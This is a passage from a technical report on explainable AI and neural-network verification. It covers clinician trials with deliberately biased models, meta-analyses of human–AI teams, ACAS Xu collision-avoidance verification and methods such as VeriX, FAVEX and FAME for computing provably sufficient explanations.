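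An experiment must include wrong advice as well as correct advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped, but all the advice was correct, so persuading people to follow it more often was always an improvement.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. They judged the likelihood of three causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

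Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with it. The AI predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and were systematically biased for the other three. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The trial registration, reproduced by Syfrah, describes another that always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.

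The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see explanations, which were saliency maps of the X-rays, also called heatmaps. For the pneumonia model, the maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
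| Standard, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard, with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased, with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The harm from the biased advice was about four times as large as the benefit from the standard advice. Explanations reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made it slightly worse or undone more than half of it. Regulators had hoped to rely on heatmaps as a safeguard. The experiment gives no good reason to do so, though it does not show that heatmaps are useless.

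A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how. To discover the bias, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realize that bones do not reveal pneumonia and guess that the model was estimating age. Many clinicians also had no reason to be suspicious, because about two thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient characteristics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Training might therefore make the same heatmaps more useful, though this experiment did not test that.

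A smaller experiment also found little added value in heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

### What the pooled results say about explanations

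*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

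| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, compared with whichever is better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the person is better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People usually did better with AI support than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was more accurate alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. When people classified birds with the same set-up and an equally accurate AI, they got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

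Explanations made no significant difference to these results, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers focus less on explanations. The evidence does not fully support that proposal, because their analysis partly compares experiments that differed in other ways, such as the task and the type of AI.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks. It directly compares advice accompanied by explanations with advice alone, using data from 7,706 participants. On average, explanations improved performance slightly, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real benefit may be even smaller.

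Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the typical experiment gives people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used and found that a typical study had one session of 30 cases and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

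In conditions with explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. This may be because feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong advice. But only 24 results came from conditions with both, and no study had randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Even if feedback works, it is hard to provide in jobs where people learn the right answer months later or never.

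### Where explanations may help more

These averages may hide tasks to which explanations are better suited. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could hand any case to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of how the AI generally worked judged their own ability more accurately, and as a result they handed over cases more often and more effectively. The explanation helped them decide who should do the task, which is a different use from checking one piece of advice.

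Explanations are also promising for debugging, because a developer can compare hundreds of heatmaps and take time to investigate a strange pattern, whereas a clinician has to decide about one patient from one heatmap. In the clinician experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs, which is the kind of clue a developer would need. It is therefore plausible that explanations help experts find faults. However, the experiment tested clinicians, so it doesn't show how often developers would notice such a clue without being told that a fault existed.

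### What crowd workers can stand in for

Many experiments use crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them, assign explanations at random and deliberately give wrong advice without endangering a patient. Such experiments work well for testing whether an explanation is readable, or whether it makes people more likely to accept an answer regardless of the answer's quality.

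Experiments with crowd workers are less informative about experts. Someone who doesn't know where pneumonia appears on an X-ray can't tell that an explanation highlighting the bones is suspicious, so a failure among crowd workers doesn't imply that radiologists would fail. Success among crowd workers may not carry over to experts either. Critics cited by Nauta and colleagues warn that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over those that reflect what the network does.

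Hullman and colleagues, as cited by Berger and colleagues, argue that some experiments give participants too little information to identify the correct answer, so even a perfectly rational person would fail. Poor results on such tasks are not evidence that people misuse explanations.

A short experiment also cannot show how reliance changes over months of work. A professional may learn from the outcomes when to ignore the system, or may stop reading the explanations after seeing it succeed every day. An experiment with 30 cases, many of them deliberately wrong, would not reveal that someone had stopped reading for this reason.

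## Case studies in aviation, driving and medicine

Researchers have tried verification on a few networks designed for real jobs, mostly in aviation. The best-documented case is ACAS Xu, a system meant to prevent mid-air collisions. Verifiers proved most of the properties researchers wrote for its networks, but a later study found that the same networks could steer an aircraft into a collision.

### ACAS Xu: ten properties of 45 networks

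ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its developers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. Katz and colleagues report a concern that certified aircraft computers would not have enough memory for the table. Researchers therefore trained neural networks that imitated the table and needed less than three megabytes.

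The system gives one of five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. It uses seven quantities: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The last two determine which of 45 networks runs, with one network for each combination of nine time settings and five possible previous pieces of advice. That network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores each piece of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

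Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked each on the networks to which it applied:

| Property | Networks | Proven | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. The advice is never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
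| 4. The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–10. The advice is consistent in a particular region (one network each) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In total, they proved 130 of 171 cases and refuted 36. The runs that finished took about ten days of computing. Verifiers have since improved enough that α,β-CROWN solved every ACAS Xu instance in the 2026 competition.

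Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 was therefore too strict. The violation of property 8, however, was a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

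Even a proven property may offer little protection. Property 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with the two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet, so if both aircraft are at the same altitude, no turn the system can advise will prevent one. The proof shows that the networks do not classify this situation as safe, but not that they would have advised a turn early enough.

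### Verifying the whole control loop

Researchers call such properties open-loop because they concern a single run of the network. In flight, the network's advice changes the aircraft's position, the new position becomes its next input, and the cycle repeats every second. Closed-loop verification covers the whole sequence.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under favourable assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed advice exactly and at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from collisions:

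1. Divide all near-collisions into small groups according to position, speed, heading and the latest advice. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep the ones in which they would have given the required advice.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range.

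If no earlier states remain, that group of collisions cannot happen. If the search reaches the edge of the system's range, it has found a flight that ends in a near-collision. The method first rounds each state to a grid to keep the number of network runs finite. It doesn't analyse the inside of the network, so it works for any architecture with few inputs.

The search usually found a near-collision within a minute. The original networks also failed when Bak and Tran replayed the flights on them without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system ordered a turn that brought it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, when the intruder's relative angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the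 input range, and Bak and Tran suspect the jump caused the failure.

The method did prove safety when the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (at least 680 miles per hour), which is faster than airliners usually cruise. That proof applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs. The method also proved safety in about a minute when the two speeds were fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, so a study limited to those speeds would have reported that the system was safe.

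Simulation would easily have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft's vertical separation was shrinking. The batches averaged 0.07 near-collisions each, so at least 93 had none. With both aircraft at the same altitude, the average was about 17 per batch, but every near-collision involved an intruder much faster than the slowest one the backward search found.

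The simulations gave every speed and direction the same probability, so these numbers do not estimate the danger in real traffic. A collision avoidance system can also prevent many more collisions than it causes. The study does show that the networks are not safe throughout their operating range. However, the networks were an early prototype, so their failures are not evidence about an operational system.

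### Why ACAS Xu remains the standard example

The networks are convenient for research because they are small, have only five inputs, and already have written properties to verify. Researchers can also compare a new verifier with nearly a decade of earlier results. *The research objectives and expected outcome*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu as one of three test cases for a research project on approving machine learning, along with transcribing air traffic control speech and inspecting aircraft with cameras.

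Katz and colleagues concluded in 2017 that their success with ACAS Xu showed the technique's potential for real-world networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which concerns image-processing networks, repeats this conclusion almost word for word. But the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so success on them is weak evidence about networks that process images. By 2022, Bak and Tran had also shown that the properties proven for ACAS Xu did not guarantee safety.

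### Collins Aerospace's estimate of remaining life

Collins Aerospace and EASA studied a less dangerous application, a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. The competition benchmark described earlier, on the wear of aircraft parts, comes from the same application. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the two organizations' 2023 report, maintenance staff on the ground would use the estimates. The network does not control an aircraft in flight, but a wrong estimate could still lead staff to replace a bearing too late.

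*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the system's estimates are stable and move in the right direction, but only around each point in a test dataset. Ideally, a proof of these properties would cover every possible sensor reading.

Proving stability only around the test data leaves gaps. Suppose the data contain readings of 100 and 120, and a verifier proves stability for changes of up to 5% around each. The proofs cover readings from 95 to 105 and from 114 to 126, but not a reading of 110. Kirov and colleagues left the question of how well the local properties stand in for the global ones to future work.

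One case study used a two-step method that combined computed bounds with a simulation-based search for violations. EASA presents its project with Collins as a practical demonstration, not as the certification of a product, and lists the scalability of the tools as an unsolved challenge.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Certification normally relies on tracing each part of a program to a requirement and running tests that exercise all of the code. In the presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Collins Aerospace researcher Cofer (2023) explains why neither method works for neural networks. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and full test coverage is too easy to achieve because a single input can run every line of the code that multiplies and adds the weights.

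EASA has therefore developed guidance on "learning assurance", which covers the data and the training process as well as the finished program. Developers have to show, among other things, that a network is stable and robust. In Cofer's account, stability concerns small changes around training examples, much like local robustness in this report, while robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the permitted operating conditions.

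The ForMuLA report proposed formal methods for meeting some of EASA's objectives but did not recommend particular tools. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from the research project that used ACAS Xu, describes several areas where researchers still have to find practical ways to comply.

Progress has been slower than some early announcements suggested. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) reported that two joint projects had covered every step of learning assurance, "opening the door" to certifying the first systems that assist a human. Five years later, Kirov's keynote *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (2026) described the industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, as still in development.

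Cofer proposed starting with networks whose failure would have only minor consequences, since ordinary testing might be enough for them. He also proposed networks that take a few numerical inputs of known range, because developers might be able to verify these well enough even for critical functions. He excluded networks that process images.

### Cameras, monitors and driving

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann studied a network of the excluded kind, which uses a camera to guide an uncrewed aircraft down the centre of a runway. They combined statistical analysis with a monitor that checks the system while it runs, to gather evidence towards EASA's objectives.

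Statistical evidence, like the probabilistic guarantees described earlier, holds only for conditions similar to those in the tests. If none of the test runs took place on a wet runway at sunset, they provide little evidence of how the network performs in those conditions.

A monitor can limit the damage when a network fails. Cofer describes a collision avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a simpler backup program each proposed a plan. A separate program, the monitor, predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the two plans and chose between them. The demonstration included a deliberately defective network. Safety then no longer depends on proving the network correct, but it does depend on the monitor having accurate information about the other aircraft and on the backup plan working.

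Cofer also reports the use of Marabou to verify a Boeing collision avoidance network. The network always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. But the verification showed that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, a behavior its developers had not intended.

Car makers do not sell self-driving cars with a proof that they will not crash, but developers do use formal verification to check parts of the software, such as whether a planned path obeys certain rules given the car's internal model of the road. If the camera network fails to detect a pedestrian, the car can follow a path that obeys every rule and still hit them.

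### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Medical image classifiers also lack a full specification, so developers often offer heat maps for checking them. One way to judge a heat map is to compare it with the area a radiologist marks as diseased.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat map methods against radiologists' markings and used other radiologists as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM, a popular method, was generally the best of the seven, but all of them located disease significantly less accurately than the radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small abnormalities and those with complex shapes.

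Part of this gap may come from the coarse grid on which Grad-CAM calculates its scores. Suppose a ten-by-ten grid covers an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels, so each cell is 32 by 32 pixels. A nodule of 16 by 16 pixels within one cell fills a quarter of it. A common measure of accuracy divides the area where the map and the marking overlap by the total area they cover. A map that highlights only the cell containing the nodule would score 0.25 out of 1, even though it would direct a doctor to the right place.

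A heat map with a low score may also be accurate about the network, which may have used something other than the disease. The maps that highlighted bones in the clinician experiment would score badly against a radiologist's markings, but they showed the model's real fault. A developer who chose the heat map method with the best score might therefore choose one that hides such faults.

A hospital can therefore use the comparison to learn whether heat maps help doctors find an abnormality, but not whether the maps accurately reflect how the network reaches its output.

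### The dispute over models of the physical world

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want proofs to cover what AI systems do in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues set out the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. Bak and Tran's study has the same three parts on a small scale, with equations for how aircraft turn, a rule against passing within 500 feet, and the backward search as the verifier.

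Critics reply that nobody has such a model for the most serious threats from AI, or the data to start it from. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a human body. In 2022, simulating one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes was at the limit of what researchers could do. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. The starting data are just as hard to obtain. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain.

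Critics also point out that engineers already use formal verification on important systems without claiming to prove that the whole system is safe. NASA's engineers verified that certain internal bugs would not make the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander fail. They did not prove that the lander would land safely, which also depended on its hardware and on conditions on Mars. Even if somebody proved that a machine's design was safe, a buyer would still have to inspect the machine to know that it matched the design.

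Supporters can answer that many useful guarantees don't require a complete model. A DNA synthesizer doesn't need a simulation of the human body to refuse to produce a fixed list of dangerous sequences, and a chip doesn't need one to stop working outside a permitted area. A model can also allow for uncertainty, for instance by covering every sensor error up to a certain size. A guarantee can put an upper limit on a risk instead of ruling it out. Future AI systems might help build the models and find the proofs. The critics doubt that this help will come in time, because human experts have spent decades on the same modelling problems.

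ACAS Xu provides some support for the approach. Bak and Tran's model left out wind, sensor errors and manoeuvring intruders, but it exposed failures that most batches of simulations missed. A simplified model is especially useful for finding such failures, since a system that causes collisions under ideal conditions is unlikely to be safe under worse ones. A proof of safety in the same model is less useful, because it may not hold under the omitted conditions.

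Which side is right therefore depends largely on the task. Aircraft motion is simple enough to model well, and a list of forbidden DNA sequences is easy to write, though it does not stop someone from making a dangerous sequence that isn't on it. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, the model would have to predict how people react to what they read, and the specification would have to define what counts as misleading. The critics are right that neither is available. Guarantees for narrow devices could reduce some risks from AI, but they would not make a general-purpose AI system safe.

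### Which cases get published

Too few cases have been published to estimate how often verification works in practice. *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025) lists twelve studies that applied one family of verification methods. Three tested randomly generated models, and most of the others used small or standard research datasets. One used both health data and ACAS Xu. More realistic applications continue to appear. For example, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou to check the local robustness of networks meant to detect faults on board satellites.

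Researchers also choose which networks and properties to report. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Boeing, used the verifier Venus to analyse two Boeing systems. They conclude, as do Kirov and colleagues, that their results "confirm the applicability" of verification to the cases they studied. Bak and Tran reached a negative conclusion about the networks, but their paper still reports a success for their method.

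A team whose verifier ran out of time on every property would have little to publish, and a company that found a dangerous fault in its own product might prefer to fix it quietly. Nobody knows how many such cases go unreported. Medical researchers reduce a similar problem by registering clinical trials before they know the results, and companies could register attempts to verify a network in the same way. The aviation studies described here also concern prototypes and demonstrations, so they do not show how verified networks perform over years of use.

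## Explanations backed by formal verification

Anchor uses random samples to judge whether a few features are sufficient to determine a prediction. A verifier can instead check every allowed input. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on three sets of images. Only 3% to 25% of Anchor's explanations were sufficient, as were 0% to 22% of those from SIS, a similar method. The comparison is somewhat harsh on Anchor, which only aims for features that are very likely to preserve the prediction. But it shows that an explanation can look sufficient on sampled inputs and still fail on others.

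### Deleting features one at a time

The standard way to find a minimal sufficient explanation, from which no feature can be dropped, is the deletion algorithm:

1. Hold every feature at its value in the original input.
2. Free one feature, so that it can vary together with any features freed earlier.
3. Ask the verifier whether the prediction can now change.
4. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the feature free. Otherwise, hold it again permanently.
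5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature. The features still held at the end are the explanation.

The small network g(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 4·ReLU(x2 − x1) takes inputs between 0 and 1, and its output counts as "low" if it is at most 3.5. At (1, 1), g is 3, so the label is "low". If we free x1 and hold x2 at 1, g is 4 − x1, which reaches 4 when x1 is 0. The label can change, so x1 must be held. If we hold x1 at 1 and free x2, g stays at 3, so x2 can remain free. The explanation is x1 alone, and starting with x2 gives the same result.

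If "low" means at most 2, then (1, 1) is "high" and the explanation depends on the order in which features are freed. Freeing x1 first keeps g between 3 and 4, so x1 can stay free. Freeing x2 as well would allow (0, 0), where g is 0, so x2 must stay fixed and the explanation is x2 alone. Freeing x2 first gives x1 alone. Both explanations are correct, but a user who sees only one of them may wrongly conclude that the other feature is irrelevant.

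This example also shows why a program can't test each feature separately and free every one that passes. Varying either feature alone doesn't change the label, but varying both can.

A weak verifier can add unnecessary features to an explanation. If "low" means at most 6, every input is "low" because g never exceeds 4, so the correct explanation is the empty set. But with x2 held at 1 and x1 free, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3 + 4 = 7, which is above the threshold, so the verifier returns "unknown". The program then holds x1 fixed and reports it as the explanation, which is sufficient but not minimal.

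### VeriX, VeriX+ and the order of pixels

The deletion algorithm needs one query per pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024, so with a limit of one minute per query, a CIFAR-10 image could take 17 hours. The queries also tend to get harder as more pixels become free.

VeriX (Wu et al., 2023) tests one pixel at a time to see whether it can vary. Its successor, VeriX+, tests large batches. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can vary, one query replaces many. If not, the program halves the batch and tests each half. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2026), De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban reimplemented both strategies with the same verifier. On an MNIST network with only 20 ReLUs, testing single pixels took 183 seconds per image, while testing batches took 65. Both strategies produced explanations of about 71 pixels on average.

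The order in which pixels are freed had a larger effect on the size of the explanation. On a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLUs, explanations averaged 737 pixels with the order from VeriX and 357 with the order from VeriX+. VeriX+ calculates how far the correct label's score could fall if each pixel varied alone, and frees the pixels with the least effect first. De Palma and colleagues instead use the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels, which reduced the average only slightly, to 352.

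Boumazouza and colleagues call this dependence circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

### FAVEX and the pixels a verifier cannot settle

De Palma and colleagues' program FAVEX reuses work from one query to the next. If an attack fails to change the label, FAVEX starts the next attack from the altered image that came closest and changes only the newly freed pixels. It can also reuse the verifier's earlier case splits. Like VeriX+, it begins with batches of pixels, but it switches to single pixels once it finds one it can't free. On the small traffic-sign network, this switch cut the average time from 345 seconds with batches alone to 26 seconds.

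The largest network tested has 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters, and certified training had made its robustness easier to prove. Reusing case splits hardly helped on this network. On MNIST, testing pixels in batches alone was even slower than testing them one at a time, because the program had to keep more than half of the pixels fixed, so many batches failed.

More seriously, the program found no counterexamples with a limit of one minute per query. Every pixel in the explanation was there only because the verifier returned "unknown", so nobody could tell which of those pixels mattered.

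De Palma and colleagues therefore relaxed the definition of an explanation. Their "verifier-optimal explanation" puts pixels whose query returns "unknown" on a separate list and lets them change in later queries. Attacks can then change more pixels at once, so they succeed more often, and each success ends a query early. The table shows averages over three images per dataset, all computed with FAVEX.

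| Images and permitted change | Definition | Pixels in the explanation | With a counterexample | Unknown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.25 | Standard | 452 of 784 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| MNIST, 0.25 | Verifier-optimal | 457 of 784 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Standard | 731 of 1,024 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Verifier-optimal | 733 of 1,024 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

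An example from De Palma and colleagues shows that the relaxed definition can add unnecessary features. A small network classifies breast tumours from nine features. The standard algorithm holds features 6, 7 and 9 fixed, and the verifier proves that these are sufficient. The relaxed algorithm leaves feature 7 free after an "unknown" answer, which lets it find counterexamples when it frees 8 and 9. It returns 6, 7, 8 and 9, although the standard run had already proved that 8 was unnecessary. This conflicts with their formal definition, which excludes any feature that the verifier could still free. The effect is probably small in practice, since the relaxed explanations in their experiments were less than 3% larger than the standard ones.

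### Starting with a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues make each query easier by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network returns a range for each label's score that is guaranteed to include the original network's score. If the ranges show that the label can't change, it can't change in the original network either. If the ranges overlap, the program looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the counterexample doesn't change the label there, the program separates some of the merged neurons and repeats the query.

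In one of their examples, the network has three inputs and the program holds only the third fixed. With all three hidden neurons merged, the correct label's score lies between 17 and 59 and the other label's between 4 and 28. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether the third input is sufficient. After the program separates one neuron from the other two, the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22. They no longer overlap, which proves that the third input is sufficient.

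This approach reduced the average time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on traffic signs, where an explanation still took 2.8 hours, down from 6.5. If it runs to the end, it finds the same explanation as ordinary deletion. The benefit is greater for users who stop early. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the average explanation had 204 pixels, compared with 409 for ordinary deletion.

### FAME's budget for freed pixels

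FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many pixels to vary at once, without a fixed order. It uses linear bounds to calculate how much each freed pixel could reduce the correct label's lead over each rival label. A group of pixels can vary safely if their combined effect would not eliminate any of these leads.

Suppose the lead is 10 over label A and 20 over label B, and three pixels can reduce these leads as follows:

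| Pixel | Reduces the lead over A by up to | Reduces the lead over B by up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

FAME first frees pixel 3, which uses at most 30% of either lead, and then pixel 1, which uses at most 40%. Together they reduce the first lead by 5 and the second by 11. Freeing pixel 2 as well would bring the reduction in the first lead to 12, more than the available 10, so the program keeps that pixel fixed.

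These numbers come from bounds that loosen as more pixels vary. FAME therefore starts by assuming that only a limited number of pixels can change, frees as many as it can, and recalculates the bounds for the remaining ones. The result is sufficient but may include pixels that a more exact verifier could free. Running VeriX+ afterwards can remove these if the network is small enough.

On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME took 7 seconds to find explanations of 322 pixels on average, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds to find explanations of 338 pixels. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were larger, with 333 pixels compared with 313 for VeriX+.

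Boumazouza and colleagues also tested FAME on ResNet-2B, a compact CIFAR-10 network from the verification competition, on which VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. FAME's main stage took about 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The final stage should only free more pixels, but the reported average after it is 241, and the paper does not explain the drop. If the final number is right, the explanation contains about three quarters of the image, even though each pixel can change by only 2/255.

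### Models that are easier to explain

A neural additive model avoids much of this difficulty. It passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results, so the features don't interact. A program can therefore measure separately how far each feature could lower the output, and free those with the smallest effect first.

Suppose the output is 6.5 above the threshold for a positive decision, and features A, B, C and D could lower it by up to 1, 2, 3 and 6 respectively. Letting A, B and C vary lowers the output by at most 6, so fixing D alone guarantees the decision. If a program lets D vary first, only 0.5 of the margin remains, so it has to fix A, B and C. None of these can be dropped, so the second explanation is minimal but three times as large as the first.

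Once the features are in order, the program can find the point where the margin runs out by repeatedly halving the list instead of testing the features one by one. For 30 features, this takes about five queries to the full model. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the number of these queries as logarithmic. This count excludes the queries used to order the features, which involve only the small networks and can run in parallel. Refaeli and colleagues describe the worst-case total as linear.

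The table compares this method with ordinary deletion on three datasets, where deletion follows an order based on how sensitive the output is to each feature.

| Dataset | Additive method: features | Additive method: time | Deletion: features | Deletion: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 36 s | 16.3 | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| Home-equity loans (FICO HELOC) | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

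The new method found smaller explanations on two datasets but was slower on the loan data. Replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples reduced the time to 5 to 7 seconds, but only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on the loan data were sufficient. This is surprising because networks with a single input should be easy to sample. Sampling may fail partly because the program keeps freeing features until little margin remains, so missing even a small dip in one network's output can invalidate the guarantee.

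The method works only on restricted models. An additive model cannot compute g, because ReLU(x2 − x1) depends on both inputs. Refaeli and colleagues allow some interactions but require a stricter kind of sufficiency. In their example, one part of the model uses x1 and x2, another uses x2 and x3, and the program holds x1 and x3 fixed. The parts output −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 is 1, so the total is always 1 and x2 can safely vary. The stricter rule also lets x2 be 0 in the first part and 1 in the second, which gives a total of −4, so the program has to fix x2 as well. This rule lets the program analyse each part separately, but it can make explanations larger than necessary.

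### Choosing which mistake to rule out

In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) object that existing methods tend to focus on the wrong label that a network can most easily be led to predict. For a stop sign, that label might be "no passing", although confusing the stop sign with a 60 km/h sign would be far more dangerous.

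The program ViTaX lets the user name the dangerous label. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they influence the choice between that label and the correct one. It then looks for the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can change without the dangerous label overtaking the correct one. ViTaX reports this set of pixels, whereas the other methods report the pixels that must stay fixed.

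The guarantee used in their evaluation compares only the two chosen labels, so a network that never misclassifies the stop sign as a 60 km/h sign under these changes might still misclassify it as some other sign.

### Proving that an attribution is stable

Researchers can also try to prove that a feature attribution changes little when the input changes little. Without such stability, two almost identical loan applicants could receive different reasons for the same decision.

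Attributions based on slopes can fail this test even for g. At (0.5, 0.49), the slopes are 3 for x1 and 0 for x2. At (0.5, 0.51), they are −1 and 4, although the output has only risen from 1.5 to 1.54. A verifier can bound the slopes the same way it bounds the output. If x2 is larger than x1 throughout a region, the ReLU is always on and the slopes are constant, which proves that the attribution is stable. If the region includes points on both sides of x1 = x2, no such proof exists, because the attribution changes within the region.

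Randomized smoothing offers a weaker guarantee for larger networks. Bassan and colleagues cite work by Anani and colleagues (2025) that uses it to certify explanations pixel by pixel. To see how such a guarantee can work, suppose a pixel is among the highest-scoring tenth in 90% of noisy copies of an image. As explained earlier, moving the image by half the standard deviation of the noise changes this share by at most 20 percentage points. The pixel therefore stays in the top tenth in at least 70% of copies, and a majority vote across the copies still places it there. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the attribution for the original image.

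A stable attribution can still be wrong. For example, a method that gave every pixel the same score would be perfectly stable but provide no information about the network.

### Sufficient for small changes only

Whether a feature appears in a verified explanation can depend on how much the inputs can change. Suppose again that the label is "low" when g is at most 3.5. If each input can move by up to 0.4 from (1, 1) while staying between 0 and 1, g can reach only 3.4, so the label cannot change and the explanation is empty. If the inputs can move by up to 0.6, g reaches 3.6 at (0.4, 1), so the label can change and the explanation contains x1.

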